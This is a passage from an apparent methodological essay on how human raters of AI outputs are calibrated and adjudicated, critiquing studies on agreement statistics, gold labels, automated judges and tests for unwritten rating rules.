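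Afterwards, the ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for the AI's limits to 0.295 for active listening. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists' scores were especially far apart for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or might reinforce hallucinations, both with a mean absolute deviation of 0.60 points, and for those that risked supporting self-harm, at 0.57. The scores were closest for replies about ADHD, at 0.46. The average across topics therefore understates the disagreement on some of the most dangerous ones.

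On the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Careless reading can't produce such a regular pattern. In interviews afterward, the stricter psychiatrist said that to get a high score, a reply had to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

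The first psychiatrist's interview explanation shows a consistent rule, which the 90-minute session had apparently neither uncovered nor changed. The scores alone could also have meant that the psychiatrist misunderstood the scale or disliked using the top of it. Jafari and colleagues trace the overall disagreement to three clinical outlooks. One psychiatrist looked first for possible harm, another asked whether the reply would lead the person to seek help, and the third emphasized cultural context.

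This broader account is less secure. The researchers read the interviews to find explanations for patterns they had already found, and only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so it is hard to tell an outlook from ordinary strictness. Each psychiatrist rated every reply only once, so it is unclear how often they would have given the same scores again. The researchers also argue that the strictest psychiatrist's high scores for potential harm fit a coherent outlook, because a high score on those scales means more harm. But in describing their method, they say that 5 was the best score on every scale, which would make those high scores favorable.

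Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped. They argue that if long discussions led the psychiatrists to adopt one outlook, the ratings would measure "group conformity rather than independent professional judgment". They describe the risk fairly, but they didn't test longer calibration, and they acknowledge in their limitations that further refinement might address some of the differences. One added sentence about whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI would probably have removed most of the disagreement between these two psychiatrists on the AI's limits.

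That would have been an improvement if the developer's policy or a health regulator requires the disclosure. A psychiatrist who doesn't look for it is then misapplying the standard, and a meeting should correct this. If nobody with authority has decided whether the disclosure is required, a ruling would impose one psychiatrist's view on the panel. Jafari and colleagues would instead have experts declare their clinical outlook before they start, and would report the ratings by outlook.

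The team could also split this scale in two. Raters could record separately whether a reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. Psychiatrists with quite different outlooks should be able to agree on both, and the owner of the standard could then decide what a passing reply must include.

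## Adjudication and feedback from adjudicators

Calibration meetings don't resolve every disagreement, and new ones arise throughout the main rating. Adjudication settles each disagreement with a single label, and it can raise agreement in two ways. It replaces the conflicting labels on disputed items, which changes the dataset but not the raters. If the raters then learn how the adjudicator ruled, that feedback also changes how they label later items.

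Suppose two raters disagree about the chatbot reply that blamed a headache on tension and ignored the user's fall from a ladder. A senior rater fails the reply, reasoning that not mentioning medical care discourages people from seeking it. This settles the label for that reply, but the raters are as likely as before to disagree about the next one unless the senior rater explains the ruling to them. If they hear the explanation, both will probably fail similar replies the following week, and their first-round agreement will rise whether or not the ruling was right.

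### Who settles a disagreement

Majority voting takes the least extra work of any form of adjudication because the raters have already given the labels, but a rater who noticed something important has no way to tell the others. Some medical projects use the median grade instead. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a study of portable cameras for photographing the back of the eye, two ophthalmologists graded each image separately. If they disagreed about whether a disease was present, a third ophthalmologist also graded the image, and the researchers used the median of the three grades. The third grade could therefore move the result only within the range of the first two.

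Raters can also discuss an item until they agree, which has the strengths and weaknesses of a calibration meeting, or a senior rater can decide. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested AI on the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two annotators answered questions about each patient, and a senior hematologist decided whenever their answers conflicted or only one of them had answered. The team also sorted the conflicts into categories, which separated slips that wouldn't affect a clinical decision from conflicts that would change treatment. This is more informative than an agreement figure alone. However, the test left out questions that both annotators or the hematologist declined to answer, so it probably lacks some of the hardest ones.

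An outside expert may know things the raters don't and has no earlier label to defend, but an expert who advises them as they work soon becomes one of their trainers. In *SoCRATES* (2026), a test of AI mediators, two graduate students scored how close the parties to a dispute had come to agreeing. A researcher trained in negotiation reviewed their rubric, calibrated examples and resolved procedural questions. The students reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, but two people who take their questions to the same supervisor should agree more often than two who don't, even if the supervisor's answers are poor.

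### Weekly feedback on persuasion techniques

In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) tracked raters as an expert corrected them every week. Raters from two companies labeled memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling, smears and loaded language. One team labeled 9,000 memes and the other 1,000. An expert in argumentation checked 1,360 of the first team's memes and 301 of the second's.

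The raters read guidelines, watched a video in which the expert discussed examples, and labeled a practice set. Two raters then labeled each meme separately, first from its text alone and then from the whole image. Afterwards they discussed every label with a third person, the consolidator, and settled on a final list. Each week the expert relabeled 100 of the memes they had discussed, wrote a report on the errors, and met the raters and consolidators to explain them.

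| Labels compared (larger team) | Cohen's kappa, lowest to highest week |
|---|---|
| Individual raters and the expert | 0.13–0.38 |
| Individual raters and the consolidated labels | 0.2–0.5 |
| Consolidated labels and the expert | 0.46–0.61 |

Discussion evidently brought the labels much closer to the expert's. The raters' agreement with each other before discussion had no significant correlation with their agreement with the expert. Bassi and colleagues conclude that agreement alone doesn't show whether labels are correct. The conclusion is sound, but the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence for it, because the larger team worked for 13 weeks, and with 13 data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant.

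The expert found 1,102 techniques missing from the consolidated labels, 706 wrongly included, and 193 cases where the right passage was labelled with the wrong technique. Wrong labels came in bursts that affected a few techniques at a time, and they dropped quickly after the expert's next meeting with the team. Missed techniques stayed common throughout. Bassi and colleagues suggest that wrong labels usually come from misunderstood definitions, which an expert can explain, while missed techniques come from overload or lapses of attention, which explanations don't fix.

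That seems plausible, but there are other possibilities. Raters who hear that they have overused a label may simply use it less, which would reduce wrong labels but not missed ones. A better week also tends to follow an unusually bad one, with or without feedback. The larger team made significantly fewer errors over the rest of the project than in its first week, but practice might have had the same effect. Bassi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group.

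More seriously, "error" here means a departure from the expert's label. The same expert had trained the raters, so part of their progress was learning the expert's reading. The team checked whether that reading was right only through informal reviews of a sample. The expert also worked on memes that already had consolidated labels. If the expert could see those labels, they may have influenced the expert's choices, which would raise the last row of the table much more than the first. The error counts also come from consolidated labels, so they can't show directly how much the feedback improved raters' individual work.

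Bassi and colleagues also built a model for deciding how often an expert should step in. If a team errs with probability p and the expert discusses Z errors with it, the new error rate is

new error rate = p / (1 + bZ)

where b is how much the team learns from each error. In their example, b is 0.00046 and the expert checks 362 decisions. A team that gets 80 percent of decisions wrong would hear about roughly 290 errors and improve to an error rate of about 71 percent. The formula makes no allowance for a mistaken expert, so every correction counts as progress.

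### Reviewers who learned the gold labels

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, measured each rater's progress toward gold labels separately. They use "cognitive atrophy" to describe AI replies that do a distressed person's thinking for them, for example by making a decision the person could have reached with some help. Three clinical experts wrote a scheme of 20 attributes for judging conversations, produced the training materials, and agreed on the gold labels.

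Seven graduate students in clinical psychology then labeled a set of replies. They attended a workshop on their disagreements and labeled again, using a different set of replies according to the paper's appendix. The table shows how often each student matched the gold labels. For six of the attributes, a neighboring score could count as a match.

| Reviewer | First round | Second round | Change (points) |
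|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Badawi and colleagues say the six gains confirm that calibration worked. They dropped reviewer 7, who had matched the gold labels more often than reviewer 6 before the workshop but didn't move toward them afterwards. Dropping this reviewer raises the average second-round match from 77.4 to 78.8 percent and the average gain from 3.8 to 4.6 points.

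Most of the individual changes are too small to mean much. Each percentage is based on about 400 scores, so chance alone could shift it by about six points between rounds. If the second set was easier, that would also have raised nearly everyone's percentage. The gains of reviewers 5 and 6 look more reliable, and reviewer 7 did match the gold labels less often than the others in the second round.

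Badawi and colleagues kept the writing of the scheme separate from its application to avoid contamination, but the three experts who wrote it also made the gold labels. The match rates therefore show how well the reviewers learned those experts' reading, not whether reviewer 7 was a worse judge of the replies. The experts have some authority to say what their own term means, but none to say whether a reply would weaken anyone's thinking, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't measure.

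The reviewers also seem to have tended to depart from the gold labels on the same items. If their departures had been unrelated, two reviewers who each matched the gold labels 78.8 percent of the time would have matched each other at most 67 percent of the time (0.788² + 0.212²). They matched 75.6 percent of the time. Hard items could explain this, or the reviewers may have shared a reading that the experts didn't. On about 16 percent of the items, the experts' label wasn't the reviewers' most common choice. Those items would have been the best place to look for mistakes by the experts, but Badawi and colleagues emphasize the other 84 percent as evidence that the gold labels are representative.

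Five of the six remaining reviewers scored lower than the experts on average, which Badawi and colleagues consider unlikely to inflate the measured atrophy. But a lower score means more atrophy on six of the ten attributes that describe a reply, so low scores on those six would inflate it.

### Medical grades and the items nobody disputes

Medicine ought to provide better evidence about adjudication, because a more sensitive test or the course of a disease can later show who was right. Much of the research concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that specialists grade from photographs. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, noted that researchers usually regarded discussion until full consensus as the best source of reference grades but had seldom compared it with other methods. So studies tend to treat adjudicated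 grades as the truth and judge other grades against them.

Grading depends partly on tiny features such as microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels. A grader who overlooked one can look again when a colleague points to it, so discussion should settle such cases well. Discussion is less likely to settle where moderate disease begins, unless the graders have a rule to apply.

In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists in Poland graded 670 eyes. All three agreed on 385, and 98 percent of those showed no retinopathy. They disagreed about severity for all but two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. The team adjudicated the 28 eyes that had received three different grades. On the other 257 disputed eyes, two specialists presumably outvoted the third. An adjudicator who sees only three-way splits will therefore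 miss most disputes, including many about patients who need treatment.

As in calibration meetings, adjudicators usually don't review items on which the raters agree. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an AI program with 13 regional graders in a national screening program. Where the AI and the grader agreed on severity and nobody had adjudicated the image, the researchers took the agreed grade as correct. If both had missed the same damage, both were marked correct. The myeloma test likewise used the annotators' shared answers without checking them.

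The effect is modest when raters' mistakes are independent. If two raters are each wrong on 15 percent of yes-or-no questions and a perfect adjudicator settles their disagreements, each would appear to be right 87.25 percent of the time instead of 85. The effect grows when the raters make the same errors, which is likely if they had the same training.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) looked for mistakes that raters had all missed. They collected chatbot answers to medical questions and had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check each section for factual errors. The raters were unanimous on 77 percent of the 1,741 sections that had several raters, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of these. Ordinary adjudication would have covered only the 402 sections where they disagreed.

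Cecil and Freedman also had the AI model GPT-5 search for errors, and it flagged 389 sections in which no rater had found any. With a few additions, this brought the total for adjudication to 834 sections. Medical experts found errors in 84 percent of them, and fact-checkers, who compared each section with published sources, found errors in 75 percent. In 70 percent of cases, a first-pass rater had passed a section that the medical expert failed. GPT-5 wasn't enough on its own either, since it missed about a quarter of the errors that the medical experts found.

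The adjudicators often disagreed, however. Two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81 percent of the time, but they failed nearly everything, so chance alone would produce about as much agreement (alpha was 0.05). Two fact-checkers agreed 67 percent of the time. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat adjudication as a further perspective and not as the truth. The adjudicators may also have been too ready to see errors. Nearly every section reached them because someone or something had flagged it, and they didn't judge a random sample of unflagged sections for comparison.

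An outcome outside the labeling process can show whether the qualities raters agree on most are also the ones that predict results, which none of these panels could show. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, had an AI model score 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during operations, and checked whether the trainees then changed what they were doing. Two human raters scored 30 of the remarks. They agreed least on timeliness (weighted kappa 0.44) and most on encouragement (0.79), yet trainees made changes more often after remarks with high timeliness scores and less often after remarks with high encouragement scores.

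Thirty remarks are too few to rank the kappas with confidence, and encouragement may be good feedback even when the trainee has nothing to correct. But a team that kept only the scales with high agreement could have discarded one of the best predictors of what trainees did next.

### Agreement figures after adjudication

Once an adjudicator has settled every dispute, all the raters' final labels are identical. Reporting this as independent agreement would be an obvious mistake, but subtler versions of it are easy to make.

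Reporting how often raters match the adjudicated labels can be misleading, because the raters helped make those labels. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 answers and an adjudicator picks one of their two labels for each of the other 30. The raters will match the final labels on an average of 85 answers each, even if the adjudicator picks by tossing a coin.

First-round agreement among raters who have been hearing rulings for weeks is a fair estimate of how consistently this team will label the next batch. Presenting it as evidence of replicability is also a mistake, because another team won't know the rulings unless they are in the written guidelines.

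### From adjudicated labels to automated judges

Many projects use adjudicated labels to tune or test an automated judge, an AI model that scores other models' outputs. The judge can then apply one person's rulings to thousands of answers that person never sees. If the senior rater was wrong about the headache reply and a team adjusts the judge's instructions until its scores match the gold labels, the judge will repeat the mistake, and the test will mark it correct.

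For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn from experience, people labeled 732 items separately and then resolved their disagreements. An automated judge matched 96.86 percent of the resulting labels, which is good evidence that it reproduces what these people settled on. This figure can't show that the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, because that would require the labels from before the discussion. The paper's table lists the human annotators' agreement with the reference labels as 100 percent only because the annotators produced those labels.

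When a single person adjudicates, whether a judge looks strict or lenient depends on how strict that person is. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), one person marked 52.5 percent of 200 answers about medical images as correct, while three AI judges marked 50.0, 54.5 and 59.5 percent. All three might have looked strict next to a more lenient adjudicator. Choosing the judge closest to this adjudicator would also have meant accepting the adjudicator's threshold for a correct answer.

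Disagreement between human raters and an automated judge can help reveal ambiguity in a rubric. For *GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions, two research collaborators scored 120 answers and reached a weighted kappa of 0.979 with each other. Whenever the automated judge gave an answer 4 out of 5, both of them gave it 5. This changed no pass-or-fail decision, but it suggests that the two shared an understanding of the top scores that the judge's reading of the rubric didn't reflect. Retuning the judge to match them would have removed this evidence that the rubric's wording can be read in two ways.

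*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI models that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, describes a judge that depends even more directly on gold answers. The judge extracts the required points from an expert's answer to each question and checks whether the model's answer covers them. It also checks the model's claims against the expert's answer. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with those of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a judge that only gave an overall score.

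This design makes the judge's decisions easy to inspect, but an expert's omissions carry over into the scores. If the gold answer overlooks a relevant exception, a model that mentions it gets no credit for completeness and may lose points for making an unsupported claim. Chen and colleagues recognize that the judge is "only as trustworthy as the gold answers" and expert judgments behind it.

Incomplete gold labels can also make a good judge look bad. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the 389 sections that only the AI model flagged would all count as false alarms if scored against the first-pass labels. Yet the medical experts confirmed about 90 percent of all the model-flagged sections in the adjudication pool.

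### Safeguards in the adjudication process

Chen and colleagues recommend a procedure for making gold labels that guards against several of these problems. Experts label separately before any discussion, starting with a trial batch chosen for its difficult cases. The team calculates agreement before finalizing the labels, and it sends back only the disputed items. If two experts still can't agree, a neutral quality-control expert decides, so the label doesn't go to "whoever argues longer".

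Having a neutral expert decide is better than leaving the decision to the more senior of the two experts. But the neutral expert only sees cases where the two are deadlocked, and so misses those where a junior expert gives way or both experts misread something in the same way. Chen and colleagues say the workflow has been effective in practice but don't compare it with any other.

Adding a random sample of undisputed items to the adjudicator's work would help catch misreadings that raters share, particularly if the adjudicator can't tell which items are disputed. A second adjudicator could judge some of the same items, as in Cecil and Freedman's study. If the two often disagree, the gold labels depend heavily on who made them.

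Adjudicators can also form a view before they see how others voted. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models recognize how urgent a medical case is, takes this approach for 217 cases on which emergency physicians disagreed. Its adjudication prompt presents the case before the physicians' labels and includes a question about what information would resolve the disagreement. The answers could separate cases that lack a crucial fact from those in which physicians set different thresholds for urgency. However, the adjudicator must also consider the spread of the physicians' labels, so the result depends partly on how they voted.

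Limiting contact between raters and the people who wrote the guidelines makes unwritten rulings less likely. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI judges, the researchers wrote the questions and guidelines, but a separate team recruited the 46 raters and handled all contact with them. That team excluded one further rater, and the paper reports that restoring this person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result only from 72.4 to 72.3 percent.

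When human labels will be used to test automated judges, researchers can hide the judges' scores from annotators until adjudication is over. Im did this with two annotators, who disagreed about at least one aspect of 62 of the 120 conversations and settled their disagreements in a meeting. More than half of the conversations therefore have at least one label that depends on that meeting. Im also released the adjudication records, so readers can check individual rulings.

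## Tests that separate better judgment from a shared reading

Organizers often check whether training worked by comparing raters with the person who trained them. *Development of a fully deep learning model to improve the reproducibility* (2025) used dentists to classify the position of canine teeth that had not yet come through, and evaluated their training by the kappa between them and their trainer. That kappa would be just as high if the dentists had learned the trainer's mistakes.

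To tell better judgment from a shared reading, organizers need a comparison that the trainers don't control. They can compare raters' labels with known answers, with labels from people who never met the trainers, or with a second team's labels. They can also examine the raters' reasons, or their labels from before training.

### Items with known answers

The most direct test gives raters items whose correct label doesn't depend on the trainers. An organizer can plant a factual error, such as a wrong dose, in a sound answer, or use past cases with an observed outcome. If training improved the raters' judgment, they should get more of these items right than before. If they only learned a shared reading, agreement will rise while accuracy on these items stays flat, or falls where the reading is wrong.

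Baledent, Mathet and colleagues (2022), in *Validity, Agreement, Consensuality and Annotated Data Quality*, used known answers to study shared mistakes. They asked students to guess the ages of people in 100 photographs, whose true ages ran from 3 months to 97 years, and analyzed the guesses of the 42 students who completed the whole set. On average, these students guessed young people too old and old people too young. Nobody had trained them to do this, and the pattern could not have been detected without the true ages.

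The researchers also checked whether typical raters were accurate ones, by calculating how much the group's disagreement changed when each person left. The five or six least accurate students were nearly all among the least typical, but beyond them the relationship was weak. When the researchers removed the least typical students one by one, the most accurate student of all was the tenth to go. (Recalculating typicality after each removal postponed this to the 25th.)

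Baledent and colleagues consider it very risky to work without correct answers for at least part of a dataset. That seems right, but they suggest producing these answers through rounds of labeling and deliberation, which wouldn't catch a misreading the whole group shares.

*EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scoring for teaching videos, took more care over independence. Twelve experts scored videos, then scored them again while they could see an AI system's scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with scores at least two points higher or lower, and they kept only the 26 planted errors that someone could verify from the video. The experts knew that the system could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. An auditor testing raters would plant errors in the AI answers instead, but the same precautions apply. If only the researchers consider a planted error wrong,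 finding it shows only that a rater agrees with them. And raters who know about the planted errors will probably look harder than usual.

This test covers only mistakes that someone can verify. Raters may get better at noticing wrong doses but not at recognizing condescension. In the earlier worked example, trainers taught raters to accept half of all violations. If the planted violations all came from the other half, a rater's accuracy on them would rise from 85 to 97 percent, and the training would look like a success. The planted items therefore need to include borderline cases, even though independent answers are hardest to find for those.

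Observed outcomes have a different weakness, which is that a bad response can still be followed by a good outcome. A chatbot that ignored a user's fall from a ladder responded unacceptably even if the user turned out to be fine.

### Fresh raters with only the written documents

Organizers can also recruit people who had no contact with the trainers, give them the written standard and guidelines, and have them label items that the trained raters have labeled independently. If the trained raters' agreement comes from the text, the newcomers should agree nearly as often. If the newcomers' agreement is much lower, the trained raters were relying on something unwritten, or on skills that the newcomers lack. Riezler uses similar reasoning to argue for raters from outside the field.

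Newcomers should be compared with each other and with the trained team. If they agree with each other but not with the team, the text supports a fairly clear reading that isn't the trainers'. If they agree with neither each other nor the team, the text may leave the question open, or they may need practice. Letting them practice on other items first, without telling them the right answers, helps rule out inexperience as the cause.

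Researchers can also run this test on AI models, which have not attended a project's training sessions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time the full OpenAI Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied. Pairs of models agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. One model flagged 48 percent of the responses as problematic, while the other two each flagged about 36 percent.

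If a trained human team reported a kappa of 0.80 on the same responses, a reader should ask where the extra agreement came from. It might still come from the text, because people may read it more consistently than those models did. Agreement would also probably be higher on everyday requests, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their test requests to force principles into conflict.

A low kappa doesn't always mean the text is unclear. For *SpecEval*, three people judged each of 60 responses using only the relevant statement from the same OpenAI document. Kappa was low, which the researchers attribute to nearly all the responses being compliant. A sample for this test should contain enough likely violations to avoid that problem.

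A written reading can pass the test because it is replicable and still be wrong. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured ambiguity by how widely a panel of AI models differed over whether a rule was satisfied. Rewriting ambiguous rules made the panel more consistent across 5,000 real-world scenarios, and so did adding instructions for interpreting them.

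If trainers write a mistaken exemption into the guidelines, newcomers will learn it too. An organizer can test for this by giving one group only the standard and another group both the standard and the guidelines. If the two groups label one kind of case very differently, the guidelines have added something there, and someone can check whether the standard supports it.

### Two teams trained separately

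In the third test, two sets of trainers each prepare a team from the same standard, with no contact between the two groups. Both teams then label the same items. If training taught the raters to apply the standard, they should agree with the other team about as often as with their own. If it taught them their trainers' interpretation, agreement will be high within each team and lower between teams.

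Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a measure for such comparisons. They calculate a kappa from pairs of labels on the same item, one from each team. Raters who disagree with their own teammates can't be expected to agree perfectly with outsiders, so the researchers then adjust for agreement within the teams:

normalized agreement = between-team kappa / √(kappa within team A × kappa within team B)

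They adapted this from Charles Spearman's 1904 correction for measurement error in correlations. A value of 1 means the other team's raters are effectively interchangeable with one's own.

Suppose kappa is 0.78 within one team, 0.70 within the other, and 0.42 between them. Either team could publish its own kappa as evidence of reliable labels. But the geometric mean of the two within-team kappas is √(0.78 × 0.70), or about 0.74, and the between-team kappa is only about 57% of that (0.42 / 0.74).

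The same calculation works for the earlier example, in which 200 of 1,000 answers are violations and trained raters make mistakes 3 percent of the time.

| What the two teams learned | Kappa within each team | Kappa between teams | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both learned the correct reading | 0.83 and 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| One team accepts half of the violations | 0.83 and 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
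| Each team accepts a different half | 0.73 and 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Both teams accept the same half | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Comparing the two teams reveals a misreading that only one of them learned, but not which team is wrong. It can't detect a misreading that both teams learned, and they could easily learn the same one if their trainers worked from the same guidelines, came from the same company, or shared an assumption about what the standard means.

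Wong and colleagues applied the measure to four million judgments that people in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest made about facial expressions in videos. The videos and the labeling form were the same in each city.

| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Kappa between cities | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
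| Contentment, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.45 and 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

On contentment, raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other more than raters in the other two cities did, but their agreement with each of those cities was no better than chance. An organizer who hired the team with the highest kappa would have hired the one whose ratings didn't match the others'. Kuala Lumpur's raters weren't necessarily wrong, and the cause here was a difference between groups of people, not between trainers. But the result shows that high agreement within a team may not extend to other teams.

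The row for awe is a reason to publish all four numbers. Its normalized value of 0.69 looks respectable, but raters hardly agreed within either city or between the two. Wong and colleagues also note that the measure needs a method for calculating confidence intervals and more study when one label is very common. Auditors looking for violations usually face that situation.

### Reasons as well as labels

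Before any discussion, raters can write down why they chose a label, quoting the rule and the part of the answer they relied on. Someone outside the team then compares the reasons. If the raters' judgment has improved, their reasons should point to things an outsider can find in the answer and the standard. If they have learned an unwritten rule, they may all give a reason that appears in neither.

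Zhang and colleagues compared the reasons their AI judges gave. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied it. One judge passed the response because it contained nothing false. Another failed it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the requirement to be factually accurate. The labels alone would show only that the judges disagreed, while their reasons show that the document's authors need to decide whether an omission can violate that requirement.

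In another case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works and received a simplified teaching example. One judge passed the response because it revealed no confidential information. The other failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. The judges applied different rules, so clarifying either rule alone might not have made them agree. If human raters all failed this response after training and cited the section on regulated advice, an outsider could check whether that section covers a teaching example. If they wrote only that financial answers need a warning, the outsider might not find any such rule.

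People often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision. They may decide by habit and find a justification afterwards. Training can make this worse by teaching raters which reasons their supervisors accept, so a rater may follow an unwritten rule while citing a written one. Matching reasons are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, although contradictory reasons are still a clear warning.

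### Labels before and after training

Organizers who keep the labels from before training can have the same raters relabel the same items afterward and examine every change. Careless errors go in both directions and occur on all kinds of items, so correcting them should produce scattered changes. A newly learned rule should produce changes in one direction, concentrated on the cases it covers.

However, the overall direction of the changes can mislead. In the worked example, correct training would lead each rater to change about 120 answers from fail to pass and 50 from pass to fail. Most changes are from fail to pass because most answers are acceptable. Training with the misreading would lead each rater to change about 200 from fail to pass and 35 from pass to fail. The difference is much clearer when the changes are sorted by kind of answer, as in this table for training with the misreading.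 The table is based on the assumption that slips after training are unrelated to slips before.

| Kind of answer | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violations that the trainers call acceptable | 82 | 0 |
| 100 other violations | 3 | 15 |
| 800 acceptable answers | 116 | 20 |

An auditor wouldn't know which answers are violations but could sort them by topic or by the rule involved. The auditor can also use the majority label from before training as a guide. When training removes individual slips, raters move toward that majority. On the misread violations, 85 percent of the labels before training had been "fail", and the raters moved away from that label.

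Training should sometimes overturn a majority, for instance when most raters don't know that two drugs interact dangerously. A one-way change in ratings shows only where raters adopted a rule, and someone still has to decide whether the standard supports that rule.

Raters change some labels even without training, so this test, like a study of a calibration meeting, needs a comparison group that only labels the items twice. Researchers seldom measure such changes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in language research, of which only 56 reported whether the same person gave an item the same label twice. Researchers also have no agreed practice for how long to wait between rounds.

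### Inferring each rater's rules

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) infer a rater's implicit rules from the rater's labels instead of asking for reasons. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model.

The method starts with a list of concepts that might affect safety, such as weaponry or drug acquisition. For one dataset, the researchers compiled a list of 483 concepts with the help of a language model. Software marks which concepts each text contains, without judging whether they are harmful there. A simple statistical model then learns which concepts lead a particular rater to answer "unsafe". One version gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if the text mentions weaponry, or if it mentions both substances and ways of consuming drugs". Both versions treat a text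 as safe unless the concepts in it indicate otherwise.

The researchers first tested the method on labels that five AI models gave to texts in two safety datasets. It correctly predicted 71 to 83 percent of labels on new texts. The abstract reports accuracy above 80 percent, but only 5 of the 20 figures in the results are that high. The version with explicit rules found 47 to 78 percent of the texts that an AI model had labeled unsafe, so the inferred rules leave out a good deal of how these models chose their labels.

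A controlled check was more encouraging. The researchers told an AI model to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. As they should have, drug concepts distinguished the rules inferred from the first run, and weapon concepts distinguished those from the second.

They then turned to human raters in DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations with AI, each labeled by 123 people. Raters had to judge whether the AI's response was safe, even if the user had written something harmful. For each rater, the researchers looked for rules that were missing from a model fitted to safety experts' gold labels. They found three patterns:

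- Some raters labeled a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the AI had responded safely.
- Some objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the AI asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern an operational failure, meaning that raters misunderstood the task or performed it incorrectly. The remedy is clearer instructions or better training. They regard the other two patterns as policy ambiguity, because the policy doesn't make clear whether changing the subject or asking a question is good enough, and the remedy is to clarify it. Their third category is value pluralism, in which people hold different views of what is harmful, and organizers have to discuss how to accommodate them.

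The researchers looked for evidence of pluralism by comparing demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the AI replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters were more likely than older raters to consider this unsafe. College-educated raters objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which could count as medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less did not. The researchers do not claim that age or education caused these differences.

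The three categories are useful, but the researchers decide which one applies after reading the inferred rules. Someone who labels a conversation unsafe because of the user's words may have misunderstood the task, or may believe that an AI should end such conversations. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurry, and that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. *Data Annotation as Measurement* adds a problem that the three categories omit, which is that some items contain too little information for anyone to label. Raters could report this if they had an option for it.

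DICES also appears to be the AI safety dataset mentioned earlier that included known spammers, so some of the unusual rules may reflect the spammers' clicking habits.

### Looking for a rule that everyone on the team shares

Oesterling and colleagues designed their method to explain disagreement, but it could also help find unwritten rules behind agreement. They subtract the rules behind the gold labels from each rater's rules. If the trainers made the gold labels, any unwritten rule they taught would be in both sets and would be subtracted out. Finding such a rule would require comparing the trained raters with people the trainers hadn't influenced, such as newcomers with only the written documents, or with the raters' own labels from before training.

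An auditor could fit a model to each person's ratings in both groups, list the rules that are common among trained raters and rare among newcomers, and check whether each one is in the guidelines. An unwritten exemption would appear as a rule that newcomers use and trained raters don't. For example, if newcomers penalized false reassurance about symptoms and no trained rater did, the trainers might have taught the team to let it pass.

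The method can only find rules that its list of concepts can express. The list leaves out negative concepts such as "no mention of a doctor", so someone who suspected a rule about missing advice would have to add a positive version, such as "reassures the user and recommends only rest". When concepts often occur together, the model may pick the wrong one.

So the inferred rules are best treated as suspicions to test. The auditor could write pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected feature and give them to trained raters and newcomers. If only the trained raters treated the two versions differently, and the documents never mentioned the feature, that would be strong evidence of an unwritten rule. I know of no published study that has done this with trained human raters.

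### Comparing labels with other measurements

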